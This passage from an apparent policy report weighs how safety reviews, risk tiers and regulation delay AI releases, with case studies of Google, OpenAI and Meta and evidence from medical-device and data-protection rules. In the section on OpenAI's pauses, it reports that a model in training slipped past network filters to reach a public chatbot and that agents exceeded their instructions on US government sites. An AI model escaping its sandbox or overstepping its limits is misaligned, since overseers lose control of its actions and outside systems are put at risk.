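That last figure would rise quickly if AI came to do most of the research. Every other delay would also mean more lost progress if AI improved faster. Fable 5.2 scored about six points above the earlier trend, which Bogaart and colleagues treat as a single data point, and METR has estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on some tasks about twice as fast as before. If all frontier models improved at twice the trend rate, a three-month delay would mean seven points of lost progress.

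### Whether tiers or safety cases take longer

Risk tiers should usually cause shorter and more predictable delays. A developer can read the list of duties in advance, assign them to different teams and finish most of the work before the model is ready. A small improvement to the model does not change the duties as long as the model stays in its tier.

The delay comes when a model is near a threshold and the developer has to find out which tier applies. OpenAI spent 25 days gathering more evidence before it placed Astra at the Critical level. It released the model two days later, so it must have prepared most of the safeguards while it was still working out whether the level applied. Answering the same question for biology would have taken much longer, and Anthropic avoided the wait only by applying the stricter safeguards without a clear answer.

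A tier can also require something nobody can do yet, as Anthropic's staff feared their higher levels would. A safety case is more flexible because the developer can propose another way to make the model safe enough, such as offering it only to a few vetted customers.

In other respects, safety cases are more prone to delay. They need expert reviewers, who are scarce, so queues are likely. Reviewers can ask several rounds of questions, and the developer cannot know in advance how many. The evidence also applies only to one system and setting, so a new tool or a new group of users can require another review even when the model is the same.

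OpenAI's plan for training runs combines several of these risks, because it allows multiple vetoes while the model keeps changing. This could add days or months, depending on how the company organises the work.

### Ways to shorten the wait

The easiest remedy is to start the reviews at the same time. Reviewers can share one set of documents and send all their questions at once, so that the team revises the proposal once instead of five times. A quick check that rejects many proposals should still come first, so that the other reviewers don't spend time on proposals it would reject.

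Time limits help if the company decides what happens when a reviewer misses one. Passing the overdue decision to a named senior person, who makes it or finds another reviewer, works better than treating silence as approval or refusal. If silence counts as approval, a team can get a dangerous model through by submitting it in a busy week, and if it counts as refusal, the limit doesn't speed anything up. OpenAI chose the cautious default for its training monitors, which pause a run when nobody acknowledges a serious alert in time. That makes sense when a model may be escaping, but would be excessive for a late comment on a product's name.

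A company can also turn most vetoes into advice and let one person decide. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework works roughly this way. The company's leadership approves or rejects the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and a board committee oversees the decision. A single decision-maker can weigh a weak objection against a strong case for approval, but when ten people each hold a veto, one weak objection can block it.

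A single decision-maker may want to launch more than anyone else does. OpenAI's executives overrode employees' warnings about security before its models went out of control. For the few decisions that could lead to a catastrophe, it seems wise to give at least one veto to someone who isn't responsible for the launch date. A single decision-maker can also end up with the longest queue of approvals in the company, so they need a deputy with the authority to decide.

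The most promising remedy is to gather evidence during development. METR found that companies' safety policies typically call for tests during training as well as before and after deployment. If reviewers have already examined a nearly finished version, they can spend the final review on what has changed. They should still repeat the tests for dangerous capabilities, since a late round of training can improve those capabilities. But evidence that staff can halt a job within seconds remains valid after further training.

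Outside reviewers can work this way too. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from a secure environment on its premises. Assessors who already know the systems should need less time when a decision is needed. They may also become friendly with the people whose work they judge, and the pilot has rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

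To choose between these remedies, a company needs to know where the delays occur. It could record when each request arrived, when a reviewer opened it, and when the team got an answer. If a two-day review took six weeks because the request sat unopened for most of that time, adding a second reviewer would help far more than shortening the form.

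## Whether process has slowed Google and other AI developers

People who blame process for slow AI development usually point to Google. It has its own chips, a huge research staff and products with billions of users, yet it has fallen behind much smaller rivals twice in four years. Google does not publish how long its models wait for each approval, so the evidence comes from release dates, executives' statements and interviews with employees, most of whom spoke anonymously.

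### The chatbot Google kept to itself

Google had a chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. It described a conversational model called Meena in 2020 and announced its successor, LaMDA, in 2021. The Wall Street Journal later reported that executives repeatedly refused to let the public use the chatbot, at least once because it did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, two engineers who had worked on both models, left Google in 2021 to start their own chatbot company.

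Google adopted AI principles in June 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project to analyse drone footage. By December it had a formal process for reviewing new projects, products and deals. A "responsible innovation" team made the first assessment, senior experts from across the company advised, and a council of executives decided the hardest cases. Google said it had already completed more than 100 reviews. It approved most of the projects, changed some and held back a few, including a general-purpose facial recognition service.

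Four weeks before ChatGPT came out, Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president of research at Google, explained the company's caution by saying it would be irresponsible to let people mass-produce material with such models "without any controls". O'Brien (2023), in *Google’s scramble to catch up to ChatGPT may be the tech battle*, also describes a commercial reason to wait. Google depends largely on advertising next to search results, and an analyst noted that wrong answers are bad for a search engine.

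This is the clearest case of safety standards keeping a Google product from the public. But a faster review would probably not have changed the outcome, because executives knew about the chatbot and decided not to release it. Google lost time mainly because of that cautious decision, and procedure seems to have mattered less.

Google changed its mind quickly after ChatGPT's success. It declared a "code red", and The New York Times reported in January 2023 that Google planned a "green lane" for faster reviews and would "recalibrate" how much risk it accepted. The green lane suggests that Google considered its reviews slow as well as strict. On 21 March, 111 days after ChatGPT's release, Google opened a chatbot called Bard, built on LaMDA, to the public. Google's worries about its reputation were reasonable. In February, investors noticed a factual error in an advertisement for Bard, and Google's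 parent company, Alphabet, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

### From two laboratories to one

Until 2023 Google had two main AI laboratories, Google Brain in California and DeepMind in London, each training its own large language models. In April 2023 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, merged them into Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind. In October 2024, as Google's *The AI opportunity* announced, the team behind the Gemini app joined Google DeepMind, making one organisation responsible for both the model and the chatbot.

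Google was not especially slow after the merger. It postponed the first Gemini model in late 2023 but released it that December, and PYMNTS's *Google Postpones Launch of AI Offering Gemini Due to Non-English Query Challenges* attributes the delay to a problem with quality. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests, so this public paperwork did not delay the release. Google said it had tested the model before release. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the card was still missing, although Google had promised governments this kind of transparency.

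Gemini 3 followed in November 2025. It outperformed every rival and led OpenAI to declare its own code red. Google was already a giant company with dozens of products to coordinate, so size and bureaucracy are not enough to keep a developer from the frontier. They may still make it harder to stay there, since rivals released new models within months and Google had to respond.

### Why Gemini 3.5 Pro never came out

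In May 2026 Pichai said at Google's developer conference that the next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, would arrive in June. Google missed that date and another in mid-July. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) counts three missed deadlines in all.

On 16 July Bloomberg reported on the delay, drawing on interviews with ten current and former employees. They described "multiple layers of stakeholders" who help prepare each model for release, because Google builds its models into Search, Maps, YouTube and many other products. Siegler quotes the account at length in *Google (Again) Clearly Needs to Unite Their AI Clans*, including a former employee's remark that moving every department in the same direction was like boiling an ocean.

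Google's divisions were also competing with each other. Google Cloud, DeepMind and the Android team were all building AI coding tools, according to The Next Web's *Google’s next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule*. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin wanted faster progress on coding, but rival factions hindered it, as did engineers who believed that people should still write important code to meet Google's standards. Leaders had known about the problem for months. In April, Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026) described an effort to unite some of the projects.

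Employees gave several other reasons for the delay. Babu reported for Reuters that the model wrote code less well than Google wanted and that new training data in late June did not help much. One DeepMind engineer traced the weakness to the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI on chat. Google was also short of computing power. In Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*, about half a dozen current and former employees blamed poor morale. Some of them linked it to a contract with the Pentagon, and others to exhaustion from always being a step behind. Google disputes that morale caused the delay and says that a smaller share of its AI staff left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier.

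The only safety process among the reported causes is government testing.

| Reported cause | What happened | Safety process? |
|---|---|---|
| Weak coding | Google gave coding too low a priority in 2025, and the model missed internal goals | No |
| Training data | A change in late June brought disappointing results | No |
| Scarce compute | Teams competed for chips | No |
| Stakeholders and rival divisions | Many product teams took part in each release, and several divisions built similar tools | No, but it is process |
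| Low morale | Staff were exhausted or angry, and some left for rivals | No |
| Government testing | Google worked with US officials while it tested the model | Yes |

In its statement about the delay, Google mentioned its work with the government but did not give this as the reason. Its rivals dealt with the government too. OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request and released it in early July. Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 kept Anthropic's customers from using either model for part of June. Even so, by mid-July both companies had stronger models on the market than Google did.

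Slow approvals for release cannot explain most of the delay either, because Google never had a version it wanted to release. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) reports that Google discarded candidates that were not enough of an improvement over its smaller models. *追求“跑分”但“实测”平平，谷歌“新旗舰”Gemini 4被内部员工质疑* (鲍) reports that Google eventually abandoned Gemini 3.5 Pro for missing its internal goals, and cites an analyst's estimate that the computing for one frontier training run can cost up to $400 million. Even if every stakeholder had approved the model within a day, Google's flagship would have been barely better than its cheaper models.

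Poor coordination may have made the model worse earlier on. *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle* cites two people who said that limited computing capacity and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left too few resources for areas such as coding, and four who said that bureaucracy made Google release models more slowly than its rivals. Google declined to comment on either claim. If these people are right, process did slow Google down, but through arguments over chips and priorities that a company could have without any safety reviews.

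These accounts are hard to weigh. Bloomberg spoke to ten people, Reuters to seven, Axios to about six and Fortune to four, but some people may have talked to several reporters, so the total could be anywhere from ten to about 27. People who are frustrated or have left for a rival are also more likely to talk. Several sources describe the same competing coding projects, so those projects probably existed. But an engineer who waits three weeks for an answer often can't tell whether the reviewer was busy, was negotiating with another division or had found a real fault. None of the accounts breaks down the months of delay by cause.

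### Four Flash models in 106 days

Between May and early September 2026, while its flagship model was delayed, Google released four versions of Gemini Flash, its line of smaller, fast and inexpensive models. The releases spanned 106 days, with an average gap of about 35 days. Google could not have kept up this pace if its approvals always took months. Comparing Google's own models is a fairer test than comparing Google with a start-up, because the company had the same leaders, lawyers and product divisions throughout.

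Flash models are easier to improve, though. They need less computing power, so several research teams can try different approaches at once. Reviewers may also spend less time on a small model than on one that could be dangerous, and product teams may have less to negotiate. The Flash releases therefore show that process hasn't paralyzed the whole company, but it could still slow a flagship model more.

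Google appeared to be fixing its main weakness. On a test of changes to existing software, Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded about 74% of the time, as often as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and at a fifth of the cost per task, but it ranked only tenth on a broader index of AI performance.

### Gemini 4 and the changes inside Google

Google introduced its next flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September. Google at first gave access only to a small group of cybersecurity organisations and took part in the US government's voluntary process for testing models before release (Mills, 2026, *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*). Developers, businesses and consumers got access on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). A second model, Carbon, followed four weeks later on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*).

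Google's customers therefore got a new flagship 105 days after the end of June, the month in which Pichai had promised one. For the last 13 of those days, about an eighth of the total, Google had a finished model but withheld it from most customers. Those 13 days are the best available estimate of how much time Google lost to safety precautions. The estimate is rough because some testing must have happened before 30 September, and Google may have needed part of the 13 days to prepare its servers.

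Google had been reorganising since the start of the year, when it began moving researchers and chips to coding. By April it had a special coding team, with Brin and Koray Kavukcuoglu, then DeepMind's technology chief, directly involved. On 5 August Pichai put Kavukcuoglu in charge of Google DeepMind, with the final say on major decisions. Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman, and two of Gemini's original technical leaders, Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, left. Managers in the cloud division expected the change to ease their disputes with DeepMind over chips.

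The new structure may have helped Google finish Gemini 4, but Google was already training the model in July, before the new structure was in place. FutureSearch's *When will Google ship the flagship version of Gemini 4* took 21 July as the start of the main training phase. If that is right, the general release came 12 weeks later. FutureSearch had expected the release in mid-2027, partly because of the turmoil in the company, and gave it a 10% chance before 15 March.

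Google's employees disagreed about how good the model was. Some told Bloomberg that it wrote code less well than its test scores suggested, especially for the visible parts of websites and apps. Another said there was a broad consensus inside the company that it was at the frontier. Google called the criticism inaccurate. By December, Gemini 4 was among the strongest models in the world, so any setback from Google's bureaucracy in the summer was temporary.

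### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI provides a better test of how much safety precautions slow development, because it paused work for safety reasons and published the dates. Its first pause, announced in August, halted some reinforcement learning for two weeks. After the break-in at Hugging Face, staff had to review each kind of research before restarting it. They moved safety research to the more secure systems first, so some other work waited longer. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays to frontier research".

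The second pause began when an assumption in OpenAI's safety case turned out to be false. The company had assumed that a model in training could not reach the live internet, and that monitors would detect any attempt that succeeded. On 20 September the model, which was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, found a gap in the network filters and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company admitting a gap in its controls.

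OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. At the time, it was also reviewing cases from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI says the whole pause lasted 11 days, from 20 September to 1 October.

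The two pauses add up to 25 days. At the usual 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, that is worth

14 × 25/365 ≈ 1 point

Without the pauses, OpenAI might have been one point ahead of Anthropic in November instead of roughly tied for first place, but a one-point difference is too small for the index to detect. The calculation leaves out the largest planned training run, which OpenAI held back for longer, but it also treats the first pause as if all research had stopped.

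Other precautions may have cost OpenAI more. It scrapped a whole model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of security problems, although it may have reused some of the work in the next version. It also began to monitor its models much more closely, which takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If the number of chips is fixed, the amount of monitored work falls to

1 / 1.2 ≈ 83%

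of what it was. A company that monitored all its research this way would lose about 17% of its output all year round, while 25 days without any work would cost it about 7% of a year. OpenAI monitors only part of its work and can buy more chips, so its real loss is smaller. Still, a permanent burden of this kind could slow research more than a pause that makes headlines.

Scarce chips also limited OpenAI's sales. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that high demand for Astra led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan so it could save capacity for existing ones.

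OpenAI lost less than four weeks to its two safety pauses and remained a leading developer, while Google released a flagship more than three months late, mostly for other reasons. This contradicts the claim that a leading developer cannot pause for safety without losing its position. Other developers might lose more from safety process, however. OpenAI already had a very strong model to sell when its second pause began, and a company that was behind might have lost customers it could not win back. Google and OpenAI also differ in size, products, strategy and chip supply, and comparing only two companies cannot separate the effects of these differences.

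### Meta's automated reviews and Apple's assistant

In May 2025 the American broadcaster NPR reported that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its reviews of product risks, such as harm to privacy or young users. Previously, human reviewers had to approve a change to Instagram or WhatsApp before most users got it. Under the new system, a product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision from an AI system, with a list of requirements to meet before launch. Meta said it would automate only low-risk decisions and keep human reviewers for new and complicated ones.

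This could save a lot of time on small features, but it did not help with Meta's biggest AI problem that year. Meta announced a very large model called Behemoth in April 2025, then delayed it because engineers struggled to make it good enough, and never released it. Meta's product reviews had little to do with this, since they mainly covered what the company's apps do with people's data and attention.

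Meta also reorganised its AI work. In June 2025 it invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory. When Meta cut about 600 jobs there that October, Wang told staff that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision". By September 2026 Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ranked above all of Google's available models on the index where Gemini 3.8 Flash was tenth. Meta had changed its leaders, researchers, budget and decision-making within about a year, so its recovery is weak evidence for the effect of any one change. In October 2026 Google overtook several rivals while its organisation was still very large.

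Apple's delay also began with a product that did not work well enough. In June 2024 it announced a version of its assistant, Siri, that would use personal information and carry out tasks across apps, and in March 2025 it postponed the release. Its software chief, Craig Federighi, later said that the first design was not reliable enough for customers. In January 2026 Apple announced that it would base its next models on Google's Gemini. That decision supports Federighi's explanation, since Apple is unlikely to have turned to a competitor's model if its own had only needed internal approval. His statement alone would be weaker evidence, because executives have reason to say they are waiting for better quality rather than admit that departments could not agree.

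## What regulatory procedure has cost in measured cases

When a government changes a procedure for some products but not for similar ones, economists can test its effect better than by comparing Google with OpenAI. Most of their studies cover industries other than AI, and the closest match to risk tiers is the American system for medical devices.

### Moving a device to a lower class

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts each type of medical device in one of three classes. The maker of a Class I device generally only has to register its factory. For Class II, the maker usually has to show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. For Class III, it needs approval based on clinical evidence. In a survey of 204 mostly young companies, the Class II route cost $24 million on average and the Class III route $75 million.

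The FDA sometimes moves a type of device down a class, as it did with some soft contact lenses in 1994. Because the device stays the same and only the regulatory duties change, this is close to a direct test of what a tier costs. Comparing Class III devices with those in the lower Class II would not reveal that cost, because the devices themselves differ.

Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, studied 12 device types that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II and 56 that it moved from Class II to Class I. He compared each with similar types that stayed where they were:

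effect = change in the reclassified devices − change in the comparison devices

If patents rose from 8 to 20 a year for a reclassified type and from 8 to 11 for its comparison group, the estimated effect would be 12 − 3 = 9 extra patents a year. The subtraction removes anything that affected both groups, such as a general boom in patenting. The two groups had followed similar trends before the change, and companies could rarely predict when the FDA would act.

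Moving device types from Class III to Class II increased patents and new device submissions by 140% to 337%, depending on the measure and the comparison group, and later inventors cited the new patents more often. Companies that had never submitted a device before entered seven times as often, though from a base of only one every ten years for each device type. Companies with the least experience of FDA reviews increased their submissions by about 850%, and the most experienced by about 50%.

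The evidence on safety is less clear. Rogers found no consistent change in serious injuries after devices moved from Class III to Class II, but his preferred comparison suggests that hospitalisations may have risen. In comments on an earlier draft, Matthew Fiedler of the Brookings Institution called the injury results mixed and somewhat noisy. With only 12 device types, the study could easily miss a real increase in harm.

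After medical devices moved from Class II to Class I, injuries fell and hospitalisations dropped by 61% to 71%. The price of outpatient procedures that used the devices fell by 32% when Rogers used a language model to match devices to procedures, but by only about 13% when human experts did the matching. Patents rose by 62%, but measured against the preferred comparison group, this rise could have been due to chance.

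Devices became safer when the FDA moved them from Class II to Class I and stopped reviewing them. Rogers attributes this to manufacturers losing a defence in court that complying with the Class II rules had given them. Large firms, which have the most to lose in a lawsuit, improved safety more than small ones. When the FDA moved another group of devices to Class I in 2015, their makers had already lost that defence, and safety did not improve. The earlier move therefore replaced FDA review with a greater threat of lawsuits, so its results do not isolate the effect of the tier.

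The move from Class III to Class II is a cleaner test, because the legal protection stayed in place. Its main weakness is that the FDA chose devices it already thought were suited to lighter rules. Rogers therefore measured the burden of a high tier on products that may no longer belong there. Removing a randomly chosen device from Class III might bring just as much innovation but many more injuries.

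The age of the technology matters too. In Rogers's estimates, a move from Class III to Class II made the mix of reported incidents more serious for device types less than about 30 years old and less serious for older ones. For a move from Class II to Class I, the turning point was about 63 years. These ages are rough, but a plausible explanation is that after a device has been used for decades, engineers know how it fails and can write that knowledge into standards.

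### The cost of going first

Ariel Stern's *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) found that the first company to bring a new kind of medical device to market spent 34% (7.2 months) longer in the approval process than the companies that followed it. That implies about 28 months for the first company and 21 for a later one. An early version of the study (Stern 2014) used approvals from 1977 to 2007.

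Stern roughly estimates that the extra wait costs more than 7% of the total cost of bringing a new high-risk device to market. It also uses up 16% to 21% of the time a pioneer can expect to have the market to itself, according to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*. Firms short of money were 25% to 52% less common among pioneers than among followers. This fits the idea that they cannot afford the wait, although they may also be less likely to invent a new kind of device.

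Approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was. They fell meaningfully once the FDA published objective guidelines for that kind of device. Much of the delay therefore seems to come from regulators and companies working out what evidence would be enough, and only the first company to seek approval for a kind of device faces that delay. This supports writing down what reviewers will accept, even in a system that judges each product separately.

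### When stricter testing increased demand

A review can also help a product by giving customers evidence that it works. Grennan and Town (2015), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, studied coronary stents, small mesh tubes that hold open a narrowed artery. Between 2004 and 2013, the private bodies that certified stents in the EU checked only for safety, while the FDA also required evidence of effectiveness, often from a large randomised trial.

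This left American doctors with an average of 11 stents to choose from, while doctors in the EU had 39. It also meant that stents sold in both markets reached American patients ten months later than patients in the EU. But 85% of FDA-approved stents had a published clinical trial, compared with 20% of those sold only in the EU.

Grennan and Town used monthly purchases by European hospitals to test whether the extra evidence was worth anything. Some of the stents on sale in Europe were going through American trials at the time. Use of those stents became steadier and rose as results came in, while use of the others did neither. Doctors apparently learned from the trials, and hardly at all from using the stents, since nobody systematically recorded which stent each patient received and what happened afterwards.

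Grennan and Town then used a model of the market to weigh better information against fewer and later products. They could not distinguish the American rules from the best possible ones, and estimated that at least six more months of testing would make the EU market 5% to 8% more valuable to patients, hospitals and manufacturers together. These estimates depend on the model, which includes only stents that companies developed, so the study would not have detected whether the cost of trials discouraged companies from inventing better ones.

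### Duties without an approval step

Some rules require no approval but still add work and reduce income. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in May 2018 and limited what app developers could do with personal data. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. It found that about a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and that new apps then arrived 47.2% less often. The number of new apps that became popular fell nearly as much, so the losses were not limited to bad apps.

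These figures are probably too high. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) point out that Google was removing outdated and low-quality apps from its store in the same period, for the first time on such a scale. More than half a million apps had disappeared by the end of April, before the law applied. Apple's store was also subject to the GDPR but lost only about a tenth of its apps over the following quarters, much as it had before. Janßen and colleagues had no comparison group of apps outside the law's reach, because the GDPR covers any company that handles the data of people in the EU.

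In a survey of 650 German app developers, one in seven had removed an app because of the law's new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey missed developers who had given up altogether. The results suggest that the law caused a real loss of apps, but they don't support a figure as high as a third.

Thresholds can discourage growth even among firms that the rules do not yet cover. In France, a firm with 50 employees must set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* (Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, 2023) studied 182,347 French firms that started with 10 to 100 employees. The share of firms with patents generally rose with firm size, but it dropped suddenly just below 50 employees.

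Firms just below the 50-employee threshold may differ from others for many reasons, so the economists also looked at how exporters responded when foreign demand for their products grew. Most manufacturers patented more, but firms with 45 to 49 employees responded much less, apparently to avoid growing past 50.

Aghion and colleagues estimate that rules that apply from 50 employees act like a 2.6% tax on profit and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%, enough to lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. Only minor inventions became less common, because a firm with a major one expects to grow well past the threshold, so the extra duties matter less to it. The drop in innovation among firms near 50 employees is visible in the data, but the 5.7% comes from a model of the whole economy. The rules also concern labour relations rather than safety.

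An AI developer has a similar reason to stay below a compute threshold if its next model would barely cross it, but not if it plans to train far beyond it.

### Estimates for AI rules

Nearly all the figures for AI are forecasts. In April 2021, the European Commission published a study of its proposed AI Act by the think tank CEPS and two consultancies. According to DataGuidance's *Study for European Commission estimates AI regulation compliance to cost 17%*, the study estimated that compliance would add 17% to the cost of investing in AI.

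In *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?*, Center for Data Innovation analyst Mueller (2021) turned this into a much more alarming forecast that the law would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20%.

CEPS objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU’s AI Act* (2021) that he had misused its study. He had apparently applied the 17% to all spending on AI, but the main duties cover only high-risk systems, which CEPS assumed to be 10% of the total. Applying the 17% only to those systems reduces the €31 billion to about €3 billion. The 17% is also a maximum, for a company that does none of the required work already.

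The two sides also disagreed about quality management systems, the internal procedures a company uses to keep its products up to standard. CEPS put the cost of setting one up at €193,000 to €330,000, plus €71,400 a year. Mueller counted these costs in full. Commission staff left them out because most companies making AI systems already had a quality management system, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021).

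CEPS was right that its figure had been misused, but its assumption of 10% may have been too low. In appliedAI's sample, anywhere from 18% to 58% of systems could have been high-risk. If high-risk systems account for the same shares of spending, the same calculation gives €5.6 billion to €18 billion. Most of the dispute was therefore about which systems would count as high-risk, and lawmakers have since changed which ones do.

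In The Parliament Magazine's *€31bn cost on Europe's Innovators*, the industry group DIGITALEUROPE estimates that a firm with 50 workers that makes a high-risk AI product would pay €320,000 to €600,000 in initial compliance costs, then up to €150,000 a year. The group represents companies that would have to pay these costs, so it has a reason to choose high figures.

The estimated cost of compliance for general-purpose models is small compared with the cost of the models. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) assumed that a developer would need five extra staff for three months to test a model trained with 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, as well as outside evaluators, documentation and a quality management system. It estimated the total at about €0.8 million, or 1.34% of the investment in the model, and at €1.4 million, or 0.07%, for a model trained with 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP.

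The Future Society wanted stricter rules, and it based these figures on a draft that differs from the final law. More importantly, it counted tests and documents but not the safeguards that a developer might have to build after a bad result. OpenAI's monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, a far higher percentage than any of these.

Nobody seems to have published a measured cost of complying with the EU's code of practice or California's SB 53. The added cost may be modest for companies that already do much of what the rules require. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative searched public documents from more than a dozen companies for existing practices that matched the safety measures in a draft of the code. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 also leaves out some of the most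 demanding parts of an earlier bill that California's governor vetoed, including yearly outside audits and safety procedures before training.

The savings from loosening rules are just as uncertain. The European Commission forecast that its digital package would save companies up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029, but that figure covers more than the AI Omnibus. The consultancy ADC warned that postponing the high-risk duties could raise companies' costs, according to CFOtech UK's *ADC warns EU AI Act delay could raise compliance costs* (2026).

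AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US* calls compliance cost estimates "notoriously unreliable". It instead uses three chatbots, prompted to act as compliance officers, to estimate the hours new rules would take. This method is cheap and easy to repeat, but the result is still a forecast.

### Money and time

Even compliance costs far above these estimates would hardly affect a leading developer. In a securities filing, Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026. If compliance cost it $100 million a year, about 13 hours of revenue would cover that. A small company could not afford the same amount. The table compares Anthropic with an invented start-up that has $60 million in the bank and spends $5 million a month.

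| | Anthropic | Start-up |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance bill of $100 million a year | About 0.15% of revenue at the current rate | More than all its money |
| Three-month delay to a new model | $850 million in lost revenue, if the model would have raised revenue by 5% | $15 million in running costs, a quarter of its money, and any sales it would have made |

For Anthropic, the delay costs more than eight times as much as the bill, even before counting customers who move to a rival. The bill would put the start-up out of business, while the delay would do serious but survivable harm. A large developer should therefore care much more about how long a review takes than about the bill. It might even benefit from an expensive rule that causes no delay, because the rule would keep out new competitors.

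The cost estimates for the AI Act therefore leave out delay, which a frontier developer has most reason to fear. Good data on approval times are rare even in industries with long experience of approvals. According to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, the median time from application to certificate under the EU's current device rules is about 19 to 22 months. Steps before and after the technical assessment take up a substantial share of that time. The figures come from an industry survey with self-selected respondents, and some of them are inconsistent. From 2028, the bodies that certify devices in the EU must publish their median times. An AI regulator could commit to publishing its own from the start.

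### How far the findings apply to frontier AI

Most of the measured losses come from companies that stayed out of the market or left it. Rogers found the largest gains among small and inexperienced firms, and the GDPR study mainly concerned the many small apps. At the frontier, the price of chips already keeps out far more competitors than a $75 million approval would. A rule limited to frontier models should therefore cause a smaller loss of this kind than the device rules did. The findings apply much better to the thousands of companies that make hiring tools or medical software, which the EU's high-risk duties cover.

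A delay at the frontier could matter more, though, because there are so few developers. Customers would hardly notice if one of 500 app makers launched three months late, but they would temporarily lose a large share of their options if one of the three leading AI companies did.

The device studies also measure an approval requirement, so they are more relevant to the proposed MONITOR Act than to the EU's or California's rules for frontier models. Stern's result is especially concerning for that bill because nearly every frontier model is a pioneer in some respect. The regulator could shorten the wait by publishing guidelines on the evidence it expects, but it would have to update them every few months.

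Rogers's results on safety give little support for lighter rules at the frontier. The devices that became safer after reclassification were mostly decades old, and their makers could be sued if a device hurt someone. Frontier models are months old and fail in ways that researchers are still discovering. Liability would also be a weaker replacement for review, because a catastrophe could cost more than even the richest developer could pay. The results do support moving older AI capabilities to a lower tier once people understand how they fail.

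The stent study applies to some AI products better than others. A hospital can't easily tell how often a chatbot will invent a patient's allergy, so it might be more willing to buy one that had passed a rigorous independent test. But tests of whether a chatbot could help someone make biological weapons protect people who may never use it. Passing them will do less to attract customers, and a study of demand wouldn't measure most of their value.

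AI developers may also learn more after release than stent makers did, because they can monitor how people use models that run on the developers' own servers. Grennan and Town estimated that the stent market would become 19% more valuable if regulators could learn as much after release as they do from trials, at no extra cost. Learning this way would allow shorter tests before release for harms that are common and reversible, but it would not help with downloadable models or catastrophic harms.
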